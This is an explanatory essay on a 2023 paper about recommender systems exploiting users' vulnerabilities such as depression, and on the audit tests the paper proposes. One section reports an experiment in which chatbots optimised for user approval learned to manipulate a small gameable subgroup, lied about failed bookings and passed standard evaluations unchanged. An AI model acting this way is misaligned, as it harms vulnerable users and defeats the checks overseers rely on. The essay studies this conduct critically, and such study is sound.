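# "Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities" by Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Clemens Stachl

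## What the paper claims and what it means by vulnerability

*Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities* is a 2023 paper by Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Clemens Stachl about a risk in recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, songs, products or advertisements each user sees. Its central claim is that a system trained only to raise engagement or sales may come to use a person's depression, young age or gambling addiction to reach that goal. This can happen without anyone asking for it, without the company collecting any health data, and without its engineers knowing.

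Most large recommender systems rely on machine learning. A training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a program, called the model, until its predictions fit a long record of past behaviour, so engineers do not write rules such as "show running shoes to people who bought running socks" themselves. They do choose the optimisation target, which is the quantity the system should increase, such as clicks or watch time. The model's features are the recorded facts about each user that go into it. Some features are proxies, which correlate with a characteristic nobody recorded. Phone use at four in the morning, for example, can be a proxy for the disturbed sleep that often comes with depression.

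In a neural network, a common type of model, the features pass through layers of simple calculations, and each layer produces intermediate values called activations. If these activations differ reliably between people with and without depression, the network has an internal representation of depression, even though no column in the data was labelled "depression". As the paper uses the term, exploitation begins only when this representation influences what the system shows a person to meet its target.

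### The authors and the text

The three authors come from different fields. Strümke has a doctorate in particle physics and now works on machine learning as an associate professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, according to SAP Press' *Inga Strümke* page. Slavkovik studies artificial intelligence and machine ethics at the University of Bergen. In 2023 EUNIS, an association for university information systems, introduced Slavkovik as a professor at Bergen and chair of the Department of Information Science and Media Studies. Stachl trained as a psychologist in Graz and Munich and is an associate professor of behavioural science at the University of St. Gallen, according to Plaudit's *Endorsements by Clemens Stachl*.

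Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl posted the paper on 12 January 2023 on arXiv, a public server for papers that haven't been through a journal's review. It seems not to have been published elsewhere. The *Inga Strümke* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, was last updated in January 2026 and lists the preprint but no journal or conference version. The paper reviews the literature and proposes tests that could show whether a model uses a vulnerability. It reports no experiment because, the authors say, the data sets needed to try out the tests are not available.

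Part of the idea appeared earlier in *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (Slavkovik, Stachl and two colleagues, 2021). That paper starts from the observation that an institution cannot deal with a person directly and has to work with a model of that person, such as a passport record or an email account. It focuses on how much say the person has over each model. The data in an identity record change only if the holder and the state both agree, whereas users can edit or close their own accounts.

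A digital voodoo doll is their name for a model of a person who has no say over it. Several systems generate it from the traces the person leaves online, comparisons with other people and the outputs of machine-learning programs. A person may be classified as a woman for clicking on things that women typically click on. If those women start clicking on other things and the person does not, the person may be reclassified as a man. Deleting the doll achieves little, since whoever holds the data can generate another. The person's only remedy is to change their behavior and keep it changed, which is why the authors saw these models as a possible instrument of control.

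Slavkovik and Stachl had thus already considered vulnerabilities two years before the paper with Strümke. The 2021 text mentions them, with emotional stability as the example, among the things a voodoo doll may estimate. A voodoo doll is a kind of profile, so an auditor who obtained it could hope to find and read an entry for emotional stability. The 2023 paper deals with models that may contain no such entry. Whatever they encode about a person's depression is spread across activations that also encode everything else, so it is harder to find, and the operator can sincerely deny that it exists.

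### The definition

Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl use "vulnerability" to mean a psychological characteristic, lasting or momentary, that makes autonomous choice particularly difficult. Psychologists distinguish stable traits, such as an anxiety disorder, from passing states, such as the anxiety someone feels on a particular evening. Bipolar disorder involves both, since the disorder can last for decades while a manic phase comes and goes.

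A table in the paper pairs vulnerabilities with settings in which a business could profit from them. It pairs low impulse control with purchases inside video games, and the risk taking that accompanies bipolar disorder with online gambling. Elsewhere, the paper connects low impulse control with targeted advertising and compulsive buying.

The pairing of a characteristic with a decision matters because the characteristic does no damage by itself. Low impulse control does little harm in a public library, but a person with the same trait can lose a month's rent in a game that sells extra lives at the press of a button. An auditor therefore has to name both the characteristic and the decision it makes difficult, rather than ask whether a model exploits "vulnerability" in general.

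Someone also has to decide which characteristics count as vulnerabilities. The authors point out that anti-discrimination law usually defines the groups it protects, whereas many mental health conditions lack even a clear set of diagnostic features. They want an expert in human psychology to judge whether the inputs a model relies on are informative about a vulnerability, and they call on regulators to work with behavioural scientists and specialists in AI ethics.

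Young age, one of the paper's leading examples of vulnerability, does not fit the definition by itself because it is not a psychological characteristic. It qualifies only through traits that tend to accompany it, such as weaker self-control, and these vary a good deal among fifteen-year-olds. It is also unclear whether "particularly difficult" means more difficult than for other people or more difficult than for the same person on a better day. On the first reading, the vulnerable are a minority whom a clinician could in principle identify, while on the second, nearly everyone is vulnerable some of the time. The inclusion of momentary states suggests the second reading, but most of the examples are diagnoses or close to diagnoses, which suggests the first.

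### Does the weakness lie in the user?

Several critics think lawmakers and policymakers look for the source of users' vulnerability in the wrong place. In *Vulnerable by Design*, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues criticize policy documents that describe vulnerable users by age, disability and similar characteristics. They argue that such descriptions rest on the assumption that the recommender system is sound and the problem lies with certain users, when the design may be making people vulnerable. Their example is dieting videos, which do no harm to many viewers but may harm someone with an eating disorder who sees a great many of them. The policy definitions do not explicitly mention people with eating disorders.

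The example is weaker than the thesis. The person in it has a diagnosis, which Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl would readily call a trait. The research on excessive video streaming that Nyhan and colleagues cite has much the same problem. It connects overuse with recommendations in combination with loneliness, depression, low self-esteem and poor self-control, which suggests that design and disposition act together but hardly shows that design alone can cause overuse. Nyhan and colleagues, who ran no study themselves, end by asking for research on users whom the present categories leave out.

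Consumer law scholars have developed a more thorough version of the objection. In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) use "digital vulnerability" for a condition that all consumers share. It arises from the architecture of online marketplaces, the continuing relationship between seller and customer, and the data the seller gathers. A seller can keep testing variations of a page or message and build up a persuasion profile, a set of estimates of how well different kinds of influence work on one individual. One shopper may be swayed by "only two left in stock", another by praise from previous buyers, though neither is ill or belongs to a group that anyone would think of protecting. Since every consumer has a persuasion profile, Helberger and colleagues see little distinction left between ordinary consumers and vulnerable ones. They also take up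 the complaint that singling out weak groups stigmatises and patronises their members.

Both papers draw on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that vulnerability comes with having a body and that no one can avoid it. So broad a notion doesn't help a regulator decide whom to protect first. Helberger and colleagues mention one legal scholar, Reich, who wants to keep vulnerability separate from mere consumer weakness for this reason. Fineman also concedes that some people are more vulnerable than others. In 2016, the European Commission took an intermediate position by describing consumer vulnerability as situational, meaning that the same consumer can be vulnerable in one situation and not in others.

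Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl are closer to that middle position than to the lists of groups that the critics attack. A case from *Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) illustrates the difference. A neurotypical man goes through a trauma, starts drinking to cope and becomes attached to a companion chatbot. He belongs to no legally protected group, so he gets no special protection. Under a definition that includes momentary states, he is vulnerable for as long as his distress makes choices difficult. Under one that depends on context, he is vulnerable when he deals with the chatbot or sees advertisements for alcohol, but perhaps not when he shops for a lawnmower.

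Part of the objection still holds. A momentary state is a fact about the person, and Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl treat it as existing before the model detects it. They do warn that exploitation may worsen the condition of people who are already vulnerable. But their definition doesn't include where a weakness came from, so it doesn't distinguish a compulsion that someone brought to a video service from one that months of recommendations produced. It is also hard to apply to a shopper who can't resist "only two left in stock", whose susceptibility is real and profitable, though psychiatry has no name for it.

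A practical reason to accept these gaps is that most of the paper's tests compare people who have a given vulnerability with people who do not, and a condition that everybody shares leaves no comparison group. But this means that a video feed that made all of its users compulsive to the same degree would pass, because the tests would find no difference between the groups.

### Can exploitation be manipulation if nobody intends it?

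The authors write that decisions based on hidden representations of vulnerability "could be considered manipulative". The caution is warranted, because manipulation normally suggests a manipulator with a plan. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) includes the suggestion that people who call an algorithm manipulative may be speaking loosely, and mean that its designers, or the company they work for, are doing the manipulating. That only partly fits this case, because the designers intended to sell more, but not by using anyone's depression.

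Whether this is enough depends on what manipulation is. In an influential account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum describe it as a hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions towards the manipulator's ends. Cohen (2023), drawing on them, treats hiddenness and the exploitation of vulnerabilities as the two defining features. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, takes them to mean that hiddenness is the only necessary condition, and that the hidden influence usually works by exploiting a weakness.

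The recommender system easily meets the condition of hiddenness, since its influence may be hidden from the operator as well as the user. It is harder to establish that the system exploits a vulnerability. A shopkeeper who sells whisky to a stranger does not exploit an alcoholism he had no way of knowing about. He is harder to excuse than that if he rearranges the shelves for each customer every night, based on what that customer bought most, and deliberately avoids asking why this works. The operator of a recommender system resembles the shopkeeper in the second case, and it is unclear whether an account built on exploitation applies to him.

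Klenk thinks accounts of this type also fail for other reasons. A manager who threatens an employee's career exploits a weakness without hiding it, so even by the account's own standard, exploiting a weakness cannot be a reliable sign of manipulation. And if manipulation has to be hidden, victims could apparently undo it by paying closer attention, which shifts the burden onto them.

Klenk's alternative is the indifference view, which defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose means are not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. One of his examples is a politician who puts a picture of foreign-looking people in an advertisement because it will stir up xenophobia, and not because it shows voters any reason to vote one way or the other. Similarly, an operator uses a recommender system manipulatively if it is set to choose content in order to hold people's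 attention, and not in order to give them reasons to buy or believe something. Manipulation doesn't require ill will, and the choice of means need not be conscious. Klenk excludes only purely accidental influence.

Klenk's view deals neatly with the missing intention. When training settles on showing advertisements at night to people who cannot sleep, nobody chose that means, but it is not an accident either, because the procedure kept it for its effect on a target the operator chose. However, the view is too broad. It implies that a music service that maximises listening time manipulates its cheerful, well-rested listeners in the same sense, whether or not the model represents anyone's vulnerability. For Klenk, vulnerability does not affect whether an influence is manipulative, though it may affect how wrong the manipulation is.

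The choice between these accounts matters for the 2023 paper. If manipulation requires exploiting a weakness, then finding that a model uses its users' depression goes a long way towards proving manipulation. On the indifference view, the company's choice of watch time as its target was already enough to prove it, and the finding shows how serious the manipulation is. The indifference view can also exclude cases that Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl would want to object to. If an operator honestly built a system to inform people, and the system still keeps steering a gambling addict towards casinos, it does not manipulate anyone by Klenk's definition, though the addict loses the same money. The three also object that such recommendations may make a vulnerable person's condition worse. That objection depends on whether models pick up these characteristics and act on them, and not on any theory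 of manipulation.

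## How a system can exploit a weakness nobody told it to look for

Strümke and colleagues explain the mechanism with the example of a depressed person on social media. The person may linger on posts about sadness and hopelessness. The platform's software records the extra seconds as interest because it cannot record any other reason for staying. It then ranks similar posts higher, the person stays longer, and the next round of training reinforces the ranking because it treats the longer visit as a success. The gloomy posts may also deepen the person's sense of worthlessness, which makes similar posts harder to scroll past.

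The system does the same for someone who likes taco recipes. The feed fills with increasingly specialised tacos, and the worst likely outcome is that the viewer gets tired of them. An engineer comparing the two records would see two satisfied users, because both people watch more than before. In the first case, though, the posts cause harm by affecting the same mood that made the person watch them, and the data doesn't record this effect.

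The example leaves open how much the system has to represent. To keep serving sad videos to someone who watches them, a model needs only an estimate of that person's taste and doesn't have to represent depression. It is more troubling when a model applies what it learned from some users to others. Suppose that users who are awake at four in the morning and ignore their friends' messages also tend to click on casino advertisements. The model can then show these advertisements to a new user who has the same habits but has never visited a gambling site. In this case the model relies on a proxy for the person's condition, which is what the 2023 paper means by exploitation.

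The argument holds only if people's behaviour reveals their psychological states, this information is valuable to companies, and optimisation finds it without instructions. The evidence for these three claims varies a good deal.

### What behaviour reveals about mood

One study cited in the 2023 paper has an unusually solid measure of depression. For *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (2018), Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues recruited 683 emergency patients who agreed to share their Facebook posts and medical records. Of these, 114 had a diagnosis of depression. Using only posts from before the first diagnosis, the researchers' model reached an AUC of 0.69. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With posts from the last six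 months before the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.72, which is about as good as the questionnaires doctors use for screening.

Patients who were later diagnosed with depression wrote more about tears, pain and hospitals, and used "I" and "me" more often. Their wording predicted the diagnosis better than the times at which they posted, which gave an AUC of only 0.54, so night-time activity is a much weaker proxy for depression than one might expect.

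Location data look even less promising. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, tried to predict depressive symptoms from the movements of people's phones. The same procedure gave an AUC of 0.82 for 57 students on a campus but 0.57 for 5,262 users across the United States. They also trained separate models for narrower groups, such as people of similar age, in case differences between users were hiding a pattern, but the average AUC fell to 0.52. Oddly, Strümke and colleagues cite this study as early evidence that machine learning can model depression from digital traces, although its main result is that a method that worked on a campus hardly worked across a wider population.

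Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl do acknowledge a different problem with the labels that such models learn from. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) examined the common practice of using online behaviour in place of a diagnosis. They trained three models to identify schizophrenia, one on Twitter users who followed a support organisation, one on users who announced that they had the illness, and one on announcements that two psychiatrists considered genuine. When tested on more data of the same kind, the models had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.95. On 29 people whom clinicians had examined, the AUCs fell to 0.20, 0.38 and 0.51. A model trained on the posts of real patients reached 0.82 on the same 29 people.

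So the information was there, but the other models mostly learned to recognise people who talk about mental illness in public. Twenty-nine is a small number, and part of the drop may be due to a change of platform, since nearly all the patients' posts were from Facebook. Researchers still use the shortcut despite the criticism. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) describes methods of poor or unknown validity as still common.

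Prediction has improved less since then than one might expect. According to *PULSE* (2026), the GLOBEM benchmark tested 18 algorithms on four collections of sensor data, and many did little better than chance at detecting depression in a collection they had not trained on. *OAK-Mind* (November 2026) still lists generalisation as a challenge.

In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) show how faint the traces are. They logged the phone and computer use of 1,146 German adults for six months and gave them a standard depression questionnaire every month. People with persistent moderate or severe symptoms did 15% of their phone activity between midnight and six, compared with 11% for people with minimal symptoms. They also spent about 22 minutes a day on entertainment apps and sites on their phones, compared with 13 minutes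 for the minimal-symptom group. On computers, worse physical symptoms such as fatigue were associated with less shopping and news use. Behaviour accounted for only 3 to 10% of the variation in symptom scores. Participants also reported worse symptoms in periods when more of their phone use than usual fell at night, so the traces reflect passing states to some degree as well as lasting traits.

A recommender system can profit from such a log even though no doctor could diagnose anyone from it, because the system only has to earn slightly more on average. If 10% of all users would click on a casino advertisement and 12% of those with disturbed nights would, showing it to the second group earns more, even though 88% of them would ignore it. The system also doesn't need a method that transfers from students to a whole country, because its operator keeps retraining it on the people it serves.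 *PULSE* mentions a study in which models inferred mood poorly across countries but much better once researchers adapted them to each country. Bad diagnostic labels can't mislead the system either if it trains only on clicks. They are more of a problem for an auditor who wants to find out what it has learned. A platform's records are also richer than Wang and colleagues' logs, which contain the app or site someone used and for how long, but not which videos they watched there.

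The 2023 paper suggests that social media may reflect conditions such as depression before a clinician or the person notices. It cites Eichstaedt and colleagues, whose model predicted depression about three months before diagnosis with an AUC of 0.62. A weak signal still limits the argument, because most of the people a model treats like its depressed users would not be depressed.

### What companies have done with such inferences

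The paper's main example of commercial use is a leaked Facebook document that the newspaper *The Australian* reported on in 2017. According to Strümke and colleagues' summary, the company could identify users as young as 14 who felt "worthless", "insecure" or "a failure", and it was interested in helping advertisers reach young people when they wanted to look good or lose weight. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by emotional state and had never used the analysis to target advertisements.

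If the reply is accurate, the document shows that insecurity was inferred and the information was pitched to advertisers, but not that it was sold. The pitch suggests that someone at the company thought advertisers would value the information. But the people behind it set out to detect insecurity, so this is not an example of a system finding a weakness by itself.

Strümke and colleagues argue that models can change moods as well as detect them, and cite a Facebook experiment, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). The researchers altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for one week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer posts containing a positive word, others saw fewer containing a negative word, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in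 the users' own posts. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, later published an expression of concern that Facebook may not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out.

Users who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.02, meaning the average shifted by a fiftieth of the normal spread between users. No other effect was larger.

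Strümke and colleagues conclude from this experiment and the literature on prediction that models of emotional states are "already being successfully developed and used to change them". The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it involved no model of anyone's mental state. A program sorted the posts by counting words, and which users lost which posts was random. The experiment also measured word use, and people may write less cheerfully among less cheerful friends without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation can't be the whole explanation, since users who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. That effect was even smaller (d = 0.008).

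The experiment shows that selecting which posts people see can slightly change what they write. Depressed users may react more strongly than average, but nobody measured which users were depressed.

Users who had positive posts removed from their feeds wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, while those who had negative posts removed wrote only 0.3% fewer. This fits poorly with the feedback loop, because positive posts did more than negative ones to keep the average user active. A platform that filled every feed with negative posts would probably be worse off. The loop in the 2023 paper depends on users who differ from the average, and a system has to identify those users to profit from them.

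### Optimisation that finds the vulnerable

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct demonstration. The researchers trained chatbots to win approval from users. A separate language model played the users and gave each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who felt tempted by drugs, violence or theft. The researchers made 2% of these users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice.

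After repeated rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Nobody had told it to look for dependent people, but it learned to treat them differently because doing so raised its approval. Suppose, to simplify, that each user approves of only one kind of answer. Giving everyone sound advice would then earn 98% approval, and encouraging everyone would earn 2%. A chatbot can reach 100% only by telling the two groups apart, so training favours whatever cue separates them.

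The behaviour was also hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Safety examples did little to prevent it, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better, though not reliably. In a separate setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking customers out of their trips instead.

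However, the researchers had built in the connection that the chatbot found. Each gameable user's background hinted that the person was gullible or too dependent on the therapist, although the result also held when the model got no hint of gullibility. The researchers also decided in advance that these users would approve of bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can find a small exploitable group if one exists and can be recognised, but it does not show how common such groups are. A recommender system also has fewer ways to exploit people, because it picks from existing items and cannot write new encouragement. But Williams and colleagues point out that operators train recommender systems on much the same kind of feedback.

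The evidence on recommender systems themselves comes from audits, in which researchers record what a platform shows to accounts they control. The *Wall Street Journal* investigated TikTok this way in 2021, and Strümke and colleagues cite its report for their depression example. They concede that such an investigation does not give researchers access to anyone's actual mental state.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran a more systematic audit in the first week of January 2026. They opened 30 new TikTok accounts. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". A program then scrolled through 40 videos a day on each account. Some accounts stayed 25 seconds longer on videos about mental health, some stayed longer on everything else, and some spent the same few seconds on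 every video. Combining the two kinds of search with the three ways of watching made six conditions, with five accounts in each and 8,727 videos in all.

Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, and between 11 and 20% for the rest. The wording of the search made little difference to these shares, though accounts that had asked for help and then kept watching got more supportive videos. Potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm, appeared in every condition.

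The percentages are rough. A language model decided which videos concerned mental health, and when a person checked a sample of 100 videos, more than a third of those the model had flagged were about something else. The same judgements controlled how long the accounts watched, so an account that spent longer on wrongly flagged videos could have received more of them, and they would have counted towards the 45%. Still, these errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

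How long the findings will hold is less certain. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier audits of the platform. The earlier researchers had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time did. Some of their conclusions changed with the choice of measure, and TikTok banned 20 of their accounts, most of them after the audit had ended. The 45% figure is best read as a result for one week in January 2026. However, the importance of watch time fits the mechanism in the 2023 paper. If hesitation is enough to shape a feed, a low mood can influence it without the user liking, following or searching for anything.

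Jamie and colleagues had no accounts that lingered on taco videos. Such accounts would probably have received many more of them, which would have illustrated the paper's point that the same procedure runs for taco videos and videos about depression. The audit shows that the system amplifies whatever people watch, but not whether TikTok's model represents depression or only an interest in videos about it.

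### Whether anyone gets worse

Neither the chatbot experiment nor the TikTok audit could measure the last step of the loop, in which the person's condition deteriorates. The audit's accounts were run by programs instructed to linger on certain videos, so it could not show whether depressed people linger on the same videos or whether the videos make them feel worse. Some people may even feel less alone after watching them. The patients in the chatbot experiment were simulated, so although some applauded bad advice, the experiment could not show whether that advice would cause a real patient to relapse.

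Studies of real people have other gaps. Wang and colleagues found that symptoms and phone entertainment rose together within the same person, but either could equally be causing the other. Kramer and colleagues changed the feeds at random, which settles the direction of cause and effect, but they counted words for a week and did not measure anyone's mental health.

A better study would change the recommendations shown to people with known diagnoses and follow their symptoms for months. Williams and colleagues give cost and ethics as reasons for not training their chatbots on real users. The ethical objection would be stronger here if researchers showed patients more of what they suspect is harmful. They could instead show fewer gloomy recommendations to a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and check whether that half improves.

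## The four tests for detecting use of a vulnerability

An auditor can ask whether a model uses a vulnerability without first determining whether its recommendations make anyone ill. Strümke and colleagues propose four questions, about the training data, the model's decisions, its activations and the features that influence its predictions. They outline a test for each, mostly using low impulse control as the example.

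### Is the information in the data?

A model can't act on depression if nothing in its data is related to depression. The auditor therefore begins by comparing the recorded features with the known symptoms of the condition. If a data set shows when people use their phones, it contains information about disturbed sleep, and the auditor flags it as suitable for modelling depression.

The paper justifies this step with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let V be a person's vulnerability status, X everything the model receives about that person, and f(X) anything the model computes from it, such as an activation or a score. The mutual information I(V; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about V, and is zero if the two are unrelated. The theorem states:

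I(V; f(X)) ≤ I(V; X)

No calculation can extract more information about the vulnerability than the data contains. If I(V; X) is zero, even the largest neural network can't single out vulnerable people.

A system can use a vulnerability only if its data contain information about it, but having that information doesn't prove use. For example, a music service might log when people listen, which gives it information about their sleep, but still recommend the same chart hits to everyone, so that its recommendations don't reflect that information.

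Almost every large record of behaviour will meet the condition. The traces of depression that Wang and colleagues found in phone logs were faint but not zero, and "Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities" doesn't define how much information is "sufficient". It is also hard to show that a data set contains no information about V, because an auditor who fails to predict V from X has only shown that one method failed. Checking features one at a time can miss information that they carry together. Activity at four in the morning may mean little until it is combined with a feature showing that the person works office hours. The paper's question is about training data, but the inequality applies to any data the model receives about the person it is making a recommendation for, so the auditor has to check that data too.

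### Does the model treat vulnerable people differently?

To examine the recommender's decisions, the auditor needs a group of people known to have low impulse control and a comparison group without it. The recommender scores the people in both groups. If it identifies significantly more of the vulnerable people as potential buyers, Strümke and colleagues conclude that it is likely to exploit low impulse control.

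An invented example shows the problem with this conclusion. Of 10,000 users, 500 have low impulse control. The table shows how many users the recommender marks as likely buyers, first overall and then separately for those who bought a lot in the past and those who bought little.

| | Low impulse control | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 205 of 500 (41%) | 745 of 9,500 (7.8%) |
| Heavy buyers | 200 of 400 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
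| Light buyers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 445 of 8,900 (5%) |

The top row may look damning only because the model ranks people by how much they have bought. It marks half of heavy buyers and 5% of light buyers, whether or not they are vulnerable. Vulnerable users would then score higher because 80% of them are heavy buyers, compared with 6% of everyone else.

That doesn't rule out exploitation, since heavy buying may itself be a symptom of low impulse control. Past purchases would then be a proxy for the vulnerability, and an auditor who compared only people with similar purchases would remove the effect they were looking for. If the vulnerable users bought more for an unrelated reason, such as higher incomes, controlling for purchases would be a fair correction. The counts are the same in both cases, so the comparison can't show whether the model exploits anyone.

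The example also illustrates the data processing inequality. An auditor who knows nothing about a user has 0.29 bits of uncertainty about that user's impulse control, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning whether the user is a heavy buyer removes 0.11 bits. Learning whether the model marked the user removes 0.03 bits, because the mark depends on impulse control only through past purchases.

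The comparison can also miss exploitation. In the chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues, average scores hid harm to a small minority of users. A recommender could likewise show casino advertisements to equal shares of both groups, but show them to the vulnerable group only at night.

The paper's alternative is to train a second model, C, to detect low impulse control. The auditor runs both models on the same people and counts how many of those C flags are also marked as buyers by the recommender. The two models can use different features, since many behaviours can be proxies for the same trait. The paper's test set consists of people whose impulse control is already known. C adds little for them, because the auditor could compare the groups directly. C is more useful for a platform's other users, whose impulse control nobody has assessed.

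C's errors matter among those 10,000 users. Suppose C detects 80% of people with low impulse control (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of everyone else (its specificity). It then flags 400 of the 500 vulnerable people but also 475 of the other 9,500, so fewer than half of the 875 people it flags are vulnerable.

If these errors are random, the recommender would mark 23% of the people C flags and 8% of the rest, a much smaller gap than the real one. If all 475 false alarms are heavy buyers, the figures become 46% and 6%, and the gap looks larger than it is. Errors of this second kind are quite likely, because C, like the recommender, learns from behaviour and may flag enthusiastic shoppers as compulsive. Any agreement between the two models would then mainly reflect who shops a lot.

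### Has the model built an internal representation?

The next test examines a model's internal activations, and the paper restricts it to neural networks. Its basic tool is a probe, which Belinkov describes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The auditor runs the records of people with known vulnerability status through the trained model, without changing it, and saves the activations of one layer. The auditor then trains a simple classifier to predict each person's status from these activations and tests it on people whose records were not used to train it.

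Strümke and colleagues recommend a version of this called a concept activation vector, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), working mainly with image classifiers. To capture the concept "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, recorded the activations each set produced, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two. The concept activation vector is at right angles to the boundary between them and points towards the striped pictures. In a recommender, people with low impulse control would take the place of the striped pictures.

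The 2023 paper treats the accuracy of this separation as a measure of how far the network has represented the vulnerability. That accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 5% of the people in the test have low impulse control, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. An untrained network is another useful comparison. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random settings, since some of the information in the input survives almost any calculation. A model trained directly on the raw data to predict the same property gives a rough upper limit on accuracy, and Model C could be used for this.

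A poor result from a simple probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form the probe can't detect. More complex probes can detect such forms, but they are also more likely to find patterns in noise.

### Does the model use what a probe can read?

Strümke and colleagues assume that if a concept is readable in a late layer, or throughout the network, the information is useful to the model and the model uses it. Experiments on language models show that this assumption is unreliable, though it seems plausible because late layers are close to the output and training could have discarded whatever didn't help.

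In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on models trained with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word embeddings, the ready-made numerical descriptions of words that the models started with.

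A recommender could acquire idle information in the same way if a company built it on user embeddings from another of its products. These embeddings are lists of numbers that summarise each user's past behaviour. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites evidence that such transferred embeddings can leak private attributes.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, the auditor has to remove or alter it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the activations just before the output, deleted the direction the probe used, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer. Deleting a direction w turns the activations h into h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which leaves everything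 at right angles to w unchanged.

A probe could tell which words began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Yet deleting this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy at 94%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, the deletion lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A probe could read parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 92% accuracy, and deleting them cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Deleting the same number of random directions only cut it to 90%, so the damage came mostly from losing that particular information. Across the six properties they tested, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much deleting it affected word prediction. Six is a small number, but the result for phrases is enough to refute the inference from late layers, since the information was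 deleted from the last activations before the output.

In the invented example, an auditor could delete the direction for low impulse control and score the users again. If the share of vulnerable people marked as buyers fell from 41% to near 8%, while deleting random directions had little effect, the model would be relying on that direction. But the direction may also encode heavy buying, in which case the auditor would still face the problem shown in the table. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this entanglement between related concepts, and also concept vectors that are inconsistent across layers.

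An unchanged result doesn't rule out that the model uses the vulnerability either. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same output by another route. They consider probes suitable for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information, but not for claiming that the model uses it. They also describe a test that copies the relevant part of the activations for one input into those for another. An auditor could copy this part from a person with low impulse control to someone without that trait, and see whether casino advertisements move up the second person's list.

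Kim and colleagues' original method included a check on influence, which the 2023 paper's example leaves out. They calculate whether a tiny step along the concept vector v would raise the model's score for a given output. This sensitivity is S = ∇h(a)·v, where a is the activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into the score. They then report the share of inputs for which S is positive. Because even a random set of pictures produces a vector, they typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and reject concepts whose results are inconsistent. For a recommender, the calculation would give the share of users whose score for a casino advertisement would rise if the model's activations for them moved slightly towards low impulse control.

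### Looking for patterns without labels

A probe can find only the property the auditor chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this limitation. It is a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each embedding by adding up a few of them. A language model can then examine the users for whom a direction is most active and name the direction.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues tested the method at Amazon in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026). They defined 75 behaviour patterns, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and gave each of 100,000 synthetic users a mixture of two to six. A language model wrote each user's purchase history, with some unrelated orders added as noise. The autoencoder recovered all 75 patterns from embeddings that averaged the products bought, and 73 from embeddings produced by a transformer, a type of neural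 network common in modern recommenders. It was less good at estimating each user's mixture, scoring 0.58 on the transformer's embeddings, where 1 is a perfect match and the best possible linear method would have scored 0.78.

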